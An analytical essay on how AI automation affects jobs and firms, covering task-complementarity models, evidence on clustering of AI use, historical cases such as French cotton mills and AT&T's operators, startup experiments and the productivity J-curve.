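
In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) examine a job in which one badly done task spoils the rest. The title refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, output in the model is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each manual task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. The firm can rent a machine to do a task at a fixed quality.

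Suppose a worker splits four hours equally among four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task equally well, the worker can spend 80 minutes on each of the others, and output rises to about 2.4. With two tasks automated, it rises to 4. Output would rise even if the first machine worked at only 43 per cent of the worker's quality, because the worker would do the other three tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

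It also explains why firms may adopt machines in bundles. Suppose a firm can rent machines for 2 units of output each, and their quality gradually improves from 1. The firm rents none until quality reaches about 1.12. At that point, one machine would leave it with 0.65 units after rent, less than the 1 unit it makes with no machines, but two would leave it with slightly more than 1. The firm therefore goes straight from no machines to two.

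Labour income can rise because automation makes the worker's remaining time more valuable. In this example, the output from an extra hour of the worker's time rises from 1 unit to about 2.5. It is less certain that the worker receives any of this gain. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job, because it then has an alternative to the worker. Employment also depends on whether customers buy more when the service gets cheaper or better.

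These gains are so large partly because the model assumes that spending twice as long on a task means doing it twice as well. This is implausible for most work. A manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on negotiating may negotiate better, but probably not in proportion to the extra time. If extra time brings diminishing returns, the focus mechanism still exists but is weaker.

In Gans and Goldfarb's example, a free machine for one task would more than double output, so they do not predict that automating the first task has little effect. Adoption is delayed only because machines are too expensive to be worth adopting one at a time.

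### Tasks that teach other tasks

In Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026), automating the first few tasks can have almost no effect, even if the machine is free. Trammell asks why employers hire people for jobs rather than buying labour one task at a time. One possible reason is that doing a task makes people better at related ones. If so, workers may keep doing a task that AI could do because they need what they learn from it.

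*The import of cross-task productivity*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an example from Trammell. A programmer spends half the time writing code and half debugging it, and AI takes over the writing. If the programmer debugs AI's code as quickly as their own, AI saves half the time. If they are 80 per cent as productive with unfamiliar code, debugging takes 62.5 per cent of the original total time, and AI saves 37.5 per cent. If they are only half as productive, debugging takes as long as both tasks did before, and AI saves no time.

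Once AI can also debug the code, the programmer no longer needs to understand it for that purpose. In the extreme case, automating the first half of the job saves no work until the second half is automated too. Trammell expects the same pattern in any cluster of closely related tasks, which he calls a workflow.

He adds that automating two jobs could have more than twice the effect of automating one if machines also learn by doing and can work on a wider range of tasks than any one person.

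The example is convincing for work where people need to know how something was made before they can fix it, but less so for booking travel or formatting references, which teach a worker little about anything else. Trammell wrote that a recent paper by Shen and Tamkin had found "basically just that", but one paper cannot show how strong these learning effects are across the economy.

### Does AI use cluster within workflows?

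Only Demirer and colleagues test their model on a broad range of jobs. Their main source is O\*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They count a task as "exposed" to AI if human raters judged that a language model could at least halve the time it takes. For actual use of AI, they rely on data from Anthropic, which matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. About 44 per cent of the tasks are exposed, and people use AI for 13 per cent.

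O\*NET does not give the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners had recorded the order. The catalogue covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups but has no information on AI, so the researchers matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15 per cent of steps had a close enough match, and they counted the rest as neither exposed to AI nor done with it.

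If the model is right, steps done with AI should be next to each other more often than chance would produce. They are, but only slightly. In O\*NET, the average run of consecutive AI steps is 1.45 steps long, which is longer than in 1,000 random reorderings. In the business processes, it is 1.16, compared with 1.09 when the researchers shuffled the steps. Most runs are therefore a single step.

Demirer and colleagues' second test was whether people are more likely to use AI for a task if they also use it for the task before or after. They compared 10,708 similar tasks across occupations. Tasks were 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if an adjacent task was too. The gap shrank to 4 to 6 points in comparisons within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity, and in these stricter comparisons AI use two tasks away made almost no difference. When the researchers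 counted only tasks classed as automated in Anthropic's data, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant.

The last test concerns fragmentation, or how scattered the exposed steps are. Among business processes with the same level of exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation goes with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In O\*NET the estimates are between −0.01 and −0.09, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the order of tasks in O\*NET is less accurate. They may be right, but the result for business processes also depends on how close a match the researchers required. It stays negative at every cut-off they tried, but ranges from −0.11 to −0.63.

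Using a language model to order the tasks is an obvious weakness, so the researchers tested it. They shuffled the steps of business processes and asked the same model to put them back in order. It ordered 70 per cent of adjacent pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and recovered the complete order in 24 per cent of cases. It did about as well on records of 215,715 real cases, including traffic fines and hospital treatment for sepsis. In one mistake, it put "Request Payment" first in a process for travel claims, although it is the second-to-last step.

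Random mistakes of this kind would tend to hide a real pattern. It would be more serious if the language model placed tasks next to each other because they share a subject, since people probably use AI for similar tasks anyway. The business processes avoid this problem in the order of steps, but not entirely in the labels. Neighbouring steps often have similar wording, so they may match similar O\*NET tasks and receive the same label.

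The tests are fair evidence that AI use clusters, but weaker evidence that it clusters because this saves on checks. They show associations, and the data do not record whether anyone checked the intermediate steps. The model also predicts that chains grow longer as AI improves, but the tests cannot show whether this has happened because they rely on usage data that Anthropic published in 2025.

### Why counts of exposed tasks mislead

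In a widely cited 2023 paper, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues found that language models could affect at least 10 per cent of tasks for around 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half of tasks for roughly 19 per cent. As Imas points out, they were clear that this measured whether AI could be involved in a job, not whether it could replace the worker. Many readers have nevertheless treated a job that is 80 per cent exposed as one about to lose 80 per cent of its work.

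Even the use of AI is hard to forecast from a count of exposed steps, because it also depends on their order. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly, so half the steps are exposed whatever their order. If the good and bad steps alternate, the work is fastest without AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, the firm has AI do them in a row, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

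Adding up the risk from each task is also a poor way to predict job losses. Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure indices built this way will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because workers can spend the time they save on the bottlenecks. But the indices could also understate the risk for jobs with very few tasks. Imas compares management consultants, who do at least seven or eight different things, with long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive. A firm that spends $10 million automating one of a consultant's tasks still needs the consultant, but if it spends the same amount automating the only task that still needs a driver, it saves the whole wage. On this argument, truck drivers may be in more danger than consultants despite a lower exposure score.

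The comparison probably makes trucking look simpler than it is, since someone still has to deal with breakdowns, paperwork and damaged loads. But it shows that forecasters need to know more than the score. Gans suggests asking which exposed tasks are bottlenecks, whether workers can use the time they save to do the rest better, and whether firms will redesign the job. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could have radiologists supervise the AI alongside their remaining work, or it could give the two roles to different people. In either case, a study that assumes the old job will survive could misjudge the effect on workers.

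Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* makes the broader objection that firms buy bundles of tasks, and that organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts. AI can help with both, but being able to draft a decision does not give it the authority to make one.

### From one workflow to the whole economy

A forecaster who watched the two-step workflow while AI quality rose from 0.70 to 0.90, and then extended the trend, would predict a time of about 10 minutes at a quality of 0.99. That is more than twice the 4.5 minutes that the model predicts. Small gains so far are therefore weak evidence that later gains will be small. They are not evidence of a coming jump either, because a workflow in which AI never becomes reliable enough for a chain would show the same small gains over the same period.

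The cost of reorganising could make the jump sharper. Demirer and colleagues do not include this cost. If it were equivalent to 2 minutes of work each time the firm did the job, the firm would not switch to the chain until quality reached about 0.94. Working time would then drop at once from about 10.2 minutes to 8.2. A higher cost would mean a longer wait and a larger drop. Mainframe users similarly delayed their move to servers because of the cost of co-invention.

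A jump in one workflow need not produce a jump in national statistics. If thousands of workflows cross their thresholds in different years, the total will rise smoothly, much as in the standard model. The important question is whether many of them will cross at about the same time. Demirer and colleagues derive an economy-wide version of their model, but they assume that all firms organise work in the same way, so their model cannot be used to answer this question.

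Evidence on AI capabilities gives some reason to think that many workflows could become worth automating at around the same time. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) studied AI performance on more than 3,000 text-based tasks, using over 17,000 evaluations by people who do those jobs. They found that AI was improving quickly across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden surges confined to a few. This is compatible with sudden changes in how firms work, because automating a chain of steps becomes worthwhile only when AI is good enough at several neighbouring ones, and broad progress improves them all together. However, workflows still differ in how difficult their hardest step is and how serious a mistake would be.

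The last tasks could also take a very long time to automate. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model machines that learn from data and can apply what they learn to other tasks. In their model, even when the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks that people do declines ever more slowly, following a power law. For example, the share might halve each time the number of years since the start doubles, reaching a half after 10 years, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 40. If a firm needs to automate every task in a workflow before it gains much, slow progress on the last few could delay the gains considerably.

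None of this predicts when workflows will change. The two-step example rates AI quality from 0 to 1, but nobody has measured where today's systems fall on that scale for a real workflow, or how many months separate 0.90 from 0.99. To turn the model into a forecast, someone would have to record how long people take to do and check each step, how often AI succeeds at it, and which mistakes the final check misses.

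Workers' skills may also change as firms reorganise work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a person can always check the end of a chain, but people may find it hard to learn to check work they have never done. *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* models an economy in which people acquire skills through their tasks and later become managers. In this model, cheaper automation can leave the economy better off or push it into a trap in which people learn too little. If people learned too little, human checks would become less reliable just as firms came to depend on them.

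Demirer and colleagues also hold the list of steps fixed. In their model, a firm can change who does each step and how it divides the steps into jobs, but it cannot add or drop steps or make a different product. A jump can therefore happen while the firm is still largely in the substitution phase, doing the same work with fewer human checks.

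## How firms find new ways to organise work

The model of AI chains assumes that a firm can compare every way of dividing its steps between people and AI and then choose the cheapest. Real managers can't make that comparison when a technology is new, because nobody knows yet which arrangement works best. Firms try different arrangements, and many choose badly. Good arrangements spread as firms copy each other and as firms that have found one take business from firms that haven't. This takes time even if every manager is eager to change.

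### French cotton mills after 1800

Cotton spinning in France is an unusually clear case because the new machines forced almost every user to reorganise. Women had spun at home on a simple wheel, one thread at a time, for merchants who brought the raw cotton and collected the yarn. British machines of the 1760s and 1770s spun many threads at once, but they nearly always needed water power or another engine, and the work required closer supervision, so spinners had to move into mills. Mill owners could not start with a long period of replacing old tools without reorganising the work, the way factory owners later did with electric motors.

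Early mill owners did not know how to build a good cotton mill. It had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two machines placed back to back, and it had to carry power to every floor, let in daylight and withstand constant vibration. Cotton dust also caught fire easily. Owners had to work out how to pay workers, too. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but a mill worker's pace depended on the whole line, and an hourly wage gave people little reason to work hard. Some owners paid whole teams, and others hired entire families. In Britain, it took about two generations to develop efficient ways of managing mill workers. Most early French owners had been traders, bankers or commercial employees, so few had relevant experience.

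Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used surveys of individual plants from around 1800 and a census that began in 1839 to trace how cotton developed compared with metallurgy and paper milling, where people had worked in plants for centuries. Metallurgy and paper milling also adopted new technology in this period, such as coal in place of charcoal and a machine for forming paper, but they could fit it into their existing plants.

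| Industry | Year of first survey | Plants in first survey | Plants in later census | Growth in output per worker | Plants that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 1806 | 340 | 528 | 82% | 5% |
| Metallurgy | 1811 | 470 | 896 | 68% | 37.7% |
| Paper milling | 1794 | 520 | 347 | 33% | 11.8% |

The growth figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. In ordinary terms, they are about 127, 97 and 39 per cent. Cotton grew more than metallurgy mostly because its surveys were further apart, as both industries grew by about 2.4 per cent a year.

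In cotton, productivity grew mostly at the bottom of the range. Output per worker nearly quadrupled there but rose by only about 40 per cent near the top. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile, and by the time of the census the ratio had fallen to 3.2. In metallurgy and paper milling, strong and weak plants made broadly similar gains. The best cotton mills of 1806 were therefore already most of the way to the productivity of the best mills a generation later, and for much of the time in between the industry was shedding its unproductive mills.

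Bad mills seldom improved; they closed, and better ones opened. An owner could retrain workers, but altering a building of the wrong shape was expensive. Only about 17 of the 340 mills survived, so at least 500 of those in the later census were new. To check whether the buildings had stayed in use under new owners, Juhász and colleagues looked at communes (the smallest French administrative districts) that had only one plant in the industry at first. Only 13 per cent of these communes still had a cotton mill at the time of the census, compared with 52.5 per cent for metallurgy plants and 24.6 per cent for paper mills in the equivalent communes.

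Surviving floor plans of 59 mills suggest that early builders were close to guessing. Before 1820, mills had up to seven storeys and ranged from square to ten times as long as they were wide. Later builders settled on about three storeys and a length roughly twice the width. Early mills close to that design were more likely to survive. The sample is small and over-represents large, well-known mills, but that bias probably leaves out some of the worst early experiments.

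In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58 per cent more productive than older ones. The gap hardly changed when Juhász and colleagues controlled for the type of machine, the number of spindles per worker and the size of the workforce, so newer machines do not explain it. If owners had mainly needed practice with the machines, the older mills should have been ahead. By the 1840s younger mills were no longer more productive, and the researchers found no such advantage in metallurgy in either period.

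Owners also seem to have learned from their neighbours. Among cotton mills in the same region in 1806, those near one of the country's best mills were much more productive. This link was less than a third as strong in the other two industries, and in cotton it had mostly faded by the 1840s. It is only a correlation, but historians have documented how the copying worked. English engineers recruited to Toulouse in defiance of British law built a mill there, then some went to work for other local owners and others set up their own mills. In Amiens, a government office paid for an English machine-builder to equip a plant on condition that the firm share what it learned.

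The comparison has a weakness, because cotton spinning was both the only one of the three industries that had to reorganise and the only new one. New industries often attract weak firms that soon fail, whatever the technology. The productivity of the youngest mills and the growth in the number of mills count against this explanation, but three industries are too few to separate the two causes completely. Juhász and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The pattern remained when they compared mills within regions, which removed much of the effect of Napoleon's trade blockade, and when they excluded plants with fewer than ten workers.

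If a mill built three years later will be much better because its owner can learn from earlier entrants' mistakes, a sensible investor may wait. But if every investor waits, there will be no mistakes to learn from. Part of the delay in adopting a new technology may therefore come from firms that understand its value.

### AT&T and its telephone operators

In France, new mills could replace old ones, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for most of the twentieth century, had to find a new way of working within an existing company. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half its staff were telephone operators, mostly young women who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard.

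Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of its system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, did not change over until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives and data on local exchanges to work out why the change took nearly 90 years.

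AT&T had capital, sophisticated managers and a subsidiary that made its equipment, so it did not face the usual obstacles to adopting new technology. It also had a strong motive to automate. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, and manual switching in big cities was becoming slower and more expensive as the network grew. But the automatic switches that AT&T tested in the early 1900s were no better or cheaper than its operators, and they did not match people on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

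The other obstacle was that operators did far more than connect calls. They timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, helped callers who didn't know a number, and dealt with faults. The company had designed its telephones, directories, prices and accounts assuming that an operator would handle every call. To replace operators, it had to find another way to do each of these things. It also needed new handsets, new wiring and sometimes new buildings, and regulators had to approve price changes. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented doing the work themselves.

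One of AT&T's most important inventions was simply to put letters beside the numbers on the telephone dial. People in large cities asked for a number by giving the name of an exchange and four digits, but dials originally had only numbers. The added letters allowed callers to dial the first three letters of the exchange. Without this co-invention, dial service in big cities might not have been possible.

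AT&T had to redesign much of what surrounded the central task before it could automate the task itself. This reverses the order that Rothschild and colleagues expect, in which firms automate steps inside an old workflow and rebuild the workflow later. AT&T still sold much the same service, so in that sense it stayed in the substitution phase throughout. A firm may therefore have to reorganise extensively even when it only wants a machine to do an existing job.

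Reorganisation explains only part of the 90 years. By the 1920s AT&T knew how to make the change, and Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the remaining wait to the economics of small exchanges. The automatic switch saved most where manual switching had become complicated, and a few operators could serve a small town quite cheaply. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed the change, but not for long enough to account for the gap. The last few decades before 1978 are therefore poor evidence of how long a firm takes to learn a new way of working. The 30 years before 1919 are better evidence, although engineers spent much of that time improving the switch.

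Competition might have shortened the wait. Thousands of independent telephone companies appeared after the original Bell patents expired in 1894, and a handful of them adopted Strowger's switch early, especially in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard at night. In 1904 AT&T sent people to study the independents' installations in several cities, and it gained more experience by buying some of the companies. The newcomers thus did some of the searching, and AT&T copied them. But a 1913 settlement with the government effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly, so no rival with a better system could take its customers in the way that new cotton mills took business from old ones. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation did not weaken AT&T's reasons to automate, since it could use capital spending to justify higher prices, and they may be right.

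Some technologies spread quickly because users have little to redesign. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else, and they adopted it quickly where it suited local conditions. Doctors could also prescribe antibiotics without changing how they practised. The number of tasks that depend on the one a machine takes over may predict how long the machine will take to spread better than how impressive it is.

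### Showing startups where to look

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) report an experiment testing whether information can shorten the search for good uses of AI. Firms must discover where and how AI creates value in their production process, a difficulty the paper calls the "mapping problem". The experiment covered 515 startups in an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. According to Buteau, in *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*, the researchers randomly assigned 255 to the treatment group and 260 to the control group. About half the startups had already launched a product, and roughly a third had revenue.

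Both groups received about $25,000 in AI credits and other tools, and both could attend three hours of technical training a week. They differed in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group learned standard lessons for entrepreneurs, such as how to identify customers and test an idea. The treatment group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of each workflow before and after the change.

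Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes some of these cases. FazeShift, a startup that collects payment on unpaid invoices, began with an eight-step process in which clerks moved data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. It had AI do the whole sequence and left the exceptions to people. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager could release features that had previously needed a designer, an engineer and a tester. This arrangement also created the new task of designing tests of whether the AI's versions improved the product.

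Over about ten weeks, treated firms found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44 per cent more than the control group's 6.1. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy, while both groups used AI about equally for research and writing. Treated firms completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent (11 percentage points) more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5 per cent less outside capital, but their demand for labour did not change.

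The revenue result is less precise than the count of AI uses. Every firm contributed to that count, but the gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above. The top tenth of each group is only about 25 companies, so a few unusually successful ones could change the figure of 1.9 substantially. *The Mapping Problem*, thinkingaides's AI-assisted notes on the full paper, mentions a chart in which 46.6 per cent of treated firms and 48.1 per cent of control firms had revenue. If those figures describe the end of the programme, the treatment increased revenue at some firms without increasing the number of firms that had any. This is hard to reconcile with the increase in paying customers, unless many of the new customers had yet to pay.

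The researchers had also registered their plans in advance. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025) lists three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the firm was still operating six months later. Revenue, the result that has attracted most attention, was on a longer list of secondary outcomes. Listing it beforehand protects against the suspicion that the researchers went looking for a favourable measure, but they did not design the trial around it.

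Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26 per cent. This estimate adds little to the 1.9-fold difference, because 2.7 extra uses at 26 per cent each compound to almost the same figure. It also assumes that the workshops affected revenue only through the number of uses, but they could also have changed which uses firms chose or made founders more ambitious.

Some of the measures rely on self-reports. Firms reported their own progress every week, and founders who had spent an hour hearing about AI may have been more likely to describe something as a use of it. Two people independently checked each reported use and removed duplicates, which helps, but nobody measured the quality of the work. The fall in capital sought is also based on what founders said they wanted, and some may just have been following the example of Ranger, a software-testing company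 in one of the case studies that had put off raising money.

The experiment is still good evidence that access to AI and technical training are not enough, because the control group had both and found fewer uses for AI. The effects were also no larger for founders with technical backgrounds or for firms that had been further ahead at the start, which fits the idea that firms lacked knowledge of where to use AI. The experiment is weaker evidence about reorganisation, because a firm can add several uses of AI without changing how it organises its work. Some firms did reorganise. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup that turned the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff into a sequence of AI modules.

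This was much faster than the spread of mill designs in France. Firms changed what they did within ten weeks, after spending an hour a week learning from other companies' experience. But the median startup had a team of four, which could agree on a new way of working quickly, and few old systems to replace. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the new arrangements last.

### Companies built around AI

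Other startups have organised themselves around AI without prompting from researchers. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared these firms with other startups of the same age and industry. Their data cover companies from Y Combinator, an American startup programme, and American firms that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

AI-native firms had 25 per cent fewer staff than the other startups. Their share of engineers was 13 per cent higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 per cent lower. Their hierarchies were flatter by about half a level of seniority. Investors valued them about as highly as the other startups, which implies roughly a third more value per employee.

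However, valuations are a doubtful measure of what a company produces, because they depend on what investors expect, and investors in these years were very keen on AI. Founders also chose whether to build around AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The comparison shows that a different kind of organisation exists and can raise money, but not that it is more productive.

Kim and Koning distinguish between using AI to change how staff work and building it into what the firm sells. They find that building AI into products is a primary way startups expand knowledge work without hiring many knowledge workers. For example, a legal software company could sell contract reviews done by its software without employing a large team of lawyers. The reorganisation would then happen partly among its customers, who would stop reviewing contracts themselves or paying a law firm to do it.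 A forecaster who studied only how existing law firms used AI would miss this change.

The change appears to go beyond a few celebrated companies. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports on research by Abhinav Gupta, Elena Simintzi and colleagues, who found that generative AI is weakening the long-standing link between a startup's growth and its headcount. Startups can now raise money and reach milestones with fewer workers. Many of these firms will presumably fail, as most of the early cotton mills did, but other firms can learn from their experiments.

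### Newcomers or established firms

Established firms have customers, data and money, but they often have little incentive to rebuild what already works. Rothschild and colleagues point out that it is hard to invest in a transformation while meeting this year's revenue targets, and that a successful new business model may take sales from the old one. Newcomers have more reason to try something different but less money to do it. Established firms may also make later reorganisation harder by adding AI tools to the old workflow, because each tool is one more thing to replace.

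Older firms that hesitate to adopt AI may be responding sensibly to costs that startups do not face. Using census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that industrial uses of AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run before bringing gains. The losses fell mainly on older businesses, though firms with growth strategies suffered less. The data concern factories and predate the current generation of AI systems, so the size of the losses may not carry over to office work.

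Whether newcomers or established companies set the pace probably depends on how hard the old design is to change. A cotton mill's design mistakes were built into its walls, so better designs spread mostly as new mills replaced old ones. An office workflow consists largely of software, job descriptions and habits, which a firm can change without moving. That should make copying better designs easier for established companies than it was for mill owners. AT&T's difficulties suggest this advantage has limits, since many of its obstacles lay in billing, pricing and what customers were used to. Banks and hospitals face similar outside constraints, and their regulators also make it harder for newcomers to enter.

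If change depends on newcomers, their growth rate limits how soon it can happen. Suppose firms built around AI produce 2 per cent of an industry's output, and the industry's total output stays constant. These firms would take about 34 years to reach half of the industry if their output grew by 10 per cent a year, 12 years at 30 per cent, and just under five if it doubled every year. Startups can double their output for a few years from a tiny base, but keeping that up across a large industry would be extraordinary. Change in much less than a decade therefore probably requires established firms to copy the newcomers or buy them.

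Firms may also find it harder to settle on a good way to organise work around AI than French mill builders did with spinning machines. Those machines improved steadily between 1806 and 1840, but the next new type did not spread until the 1840s, so builders had time to converge on a good mill design. AI is changing much faster, so a workflow designed around one year's systems may include checks that the next year's systems do not need. A company that expects this has another reason to delay reorganising.

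The gap between the best and worst users of a technology may be more informative to forecasters than the average. A wide gap among firms with the same tools means large gains are possible without further technical progress, as they were in French cotton in 1806. The speed of those gains depends on how soon weaker firms copy the better ones or close. This took French mills about a generation, even though new firms could enter freely. Startups of four people have begun the same process with AI in ten weeks, but no comparable experiment has yet measured how long it takes a company with thousands of employees.

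## How reorganisation hides in the productivity statistics

A company that reorganises around a new technology usually has to put in work before it benefits. Some staff stop making things to sell and instead redesign processes, train colleagues or organise data. Statisticians count their hours as an input, but mostly do not count the new process as output. Productivity can therefore appear to fall when firms are doing the most to raise it.

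*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this error and estimates its size for computers. The J is the shape the error gives to a graph of measured productivity.

### How the error arises

The uncounted processes and skills cause a second error later, when they help to produce goods that statisticians do count. The statisticians leave out this intangible capital as an input and treat its contribution as greater efficiency, so measured productivity is then too high. Correcting both mistakes gives:

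true productivity = (recorded output + new intangible capital) ÷ (recorded inputs + services of existing intangible capital)

A simplified version for growth rates is:

true growth = measured growth + *i* × growth in intangible investment − *u* × growth in the stock of intangible capital

Here *i* is the year's intangible investment and *u* is what existing intangible capital contributes to production, both as shares of recorded output.

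The table uses invented figures for a company with 100 staff, each of whom can make $100,000 of goods a year. Labour is its only recorded input. From year 2 to year 5, the company takes some staff off production to redesign the work. The new processes are worth what they cost in lost output, and each year they add output equal to 20 per cent of their value.

| Year | Staff redesigning work | Recorded output ($m) | New intangible capital ($m) | Intangible capital at start of year ($m) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
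|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 92 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 94 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 101 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.7 | 0 | 3.5 | 107 | 100 |

In year 2 the company makes $9 million of goods and $1 million of new processes. Its total output has not changed, but a statistician who sees only the goods reports a 10 per cent fall in productivity. By year 6 the same 100 people make $10.7 million of goods using $3.5 million of intangible capital, and the statistician reports that they have become 7 per cent more productive.

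The growth equation gives the same answer. Recorded output grows by 7.4 per cent between years 4 and 5. Intangible investment starts at 10.6 per cent of recorded output and then halves, which subtracts 5.3 percentage points. The stock of intangible capital contributes 4.3 per cent of recorded output and grows by half, which subtracts the remaining 2.1 points and leaves zero.

True productivity stays flat in this example only because the figures were chosen to isolate the error. The extra goods in year 6 are real, but the statistician wrongly attributes them to greater efficiency when they are the return on an earlier investment. The company takes until year 9 to make up for all the goods it gave up.

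Measured productivity growth is too low only in year 2, when spending on redesign jumps. From year 3 it is too high, even though the measured level stays too low until year 5. A forecaster who sees growth pick up therefore can't conclude that firms have finished reorganising.

The example also assumes that the new processes never go out of date. If they lost a tenth of their value each year, the company would need three or four people permanently working on redesign to maintain the $3.5 million, and measured productivity would settle at 103.5 instead of 107. This is likely to matter for AI because the systems change quickly.

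After adjusting for intangible investment tied to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017. This gap built up over time, and if it had opened evenly over 30 years, official figures would have understated growth by about half a percentage point a year. Measured productivity had still not caught up decades after firms began buying computers.

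The estimate uses share prices to value what the accounts leave out. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets cost, the difference may reflect unrecorded processes and skills. But it may also reflect a lack of competitors or investors' optimism, so the figure of 15.9 per cent is less precise than it looks.

### Factories that adopted AI early

The best test of the J-curve for AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of about 28,500 plants in 2021, and a separate set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms that could be followed over time. Most of the AI was of an older kind, such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will break down. Only 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021, according to a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial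 AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

The size of the early loss depends heavily on the method. McElheran and colleagues scored plants on how much they used AI. Total factor productivity was 1.33 per cent lower at plants that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between plants, after allowing for size, equipment, management and many other factors. Among the firms they followed over time, those that took up more AI between 2012 and 2017 lost about 2 per cent.

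Their third estimate is a loss of 44 per cent. Managers who expect to gain from AI are more likely to adopt it, which probably makes AI look better than it is in simple comparisons. The researchers therefore needed a factor that affects AI use but has no other connection with productivity, and they chose whether the plant manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. The estimate applies to the roughly 3 per cent of plants where heavy use of AI depended on expertise. These plants tended to use cloud computing but had less of their information in digital form than most, so they may have been poorly prepared.

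Even for those plants, the 44 per cent estimate is hard to take literally. Plants whose managers did not name the obstacle had about 6 per cent lower output per worker, but their AI use was higher by only 8 per cent of a standard deviation. Estimating the effect of a full standard deviation in effect meant multiplying the productivity difference, and any error in it, by about twelve. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 13 to 65 per cent. Managers who have never thought about AI also have no reason to complain of lacking expertise, and their plants may be unproductive for other reasons.

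McElheran and colleagues checked for this kind of problem. In single-plant firms, and in workshops that make one-off products, the managers' answers did not predict AI use. If the answers reflected some other weakness, they should still have predicted productivity there, but they did not. This makes it more likely that AI reduced productivity at some plants, but it doesn't make the estimate of the loss more precise. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports that an earlier version of the paper put the loss at about 60 percentage points.

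The losses also differ from those in the invented example, where the company turned all its lost output into something useful. McElheran and colleagues attribute much of the loss to real disruption. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Those over 25 years old also dropped some good management practices, and fewer of their ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The researchers calculate that this decline could explain about half of the productivity loss at old plants. Worse management is not an investment, so part of the loss may never be recovered.

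Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster over those four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8 per cent more, revenue by 0.5 per cent more and output per worker by 0.3 per cent more. But the gain in output per worker is less than a fifth of the earlier productivity loss of about 2 per cent, so firms had started to recover but were not yet ahead. At that pace, the average firm would need more than twenty years to become as productive as it would have been without AI. This estimate is rough because the loss and the recovery use slightly different measures of productivity, and because recovery should speed up on a J-curve.

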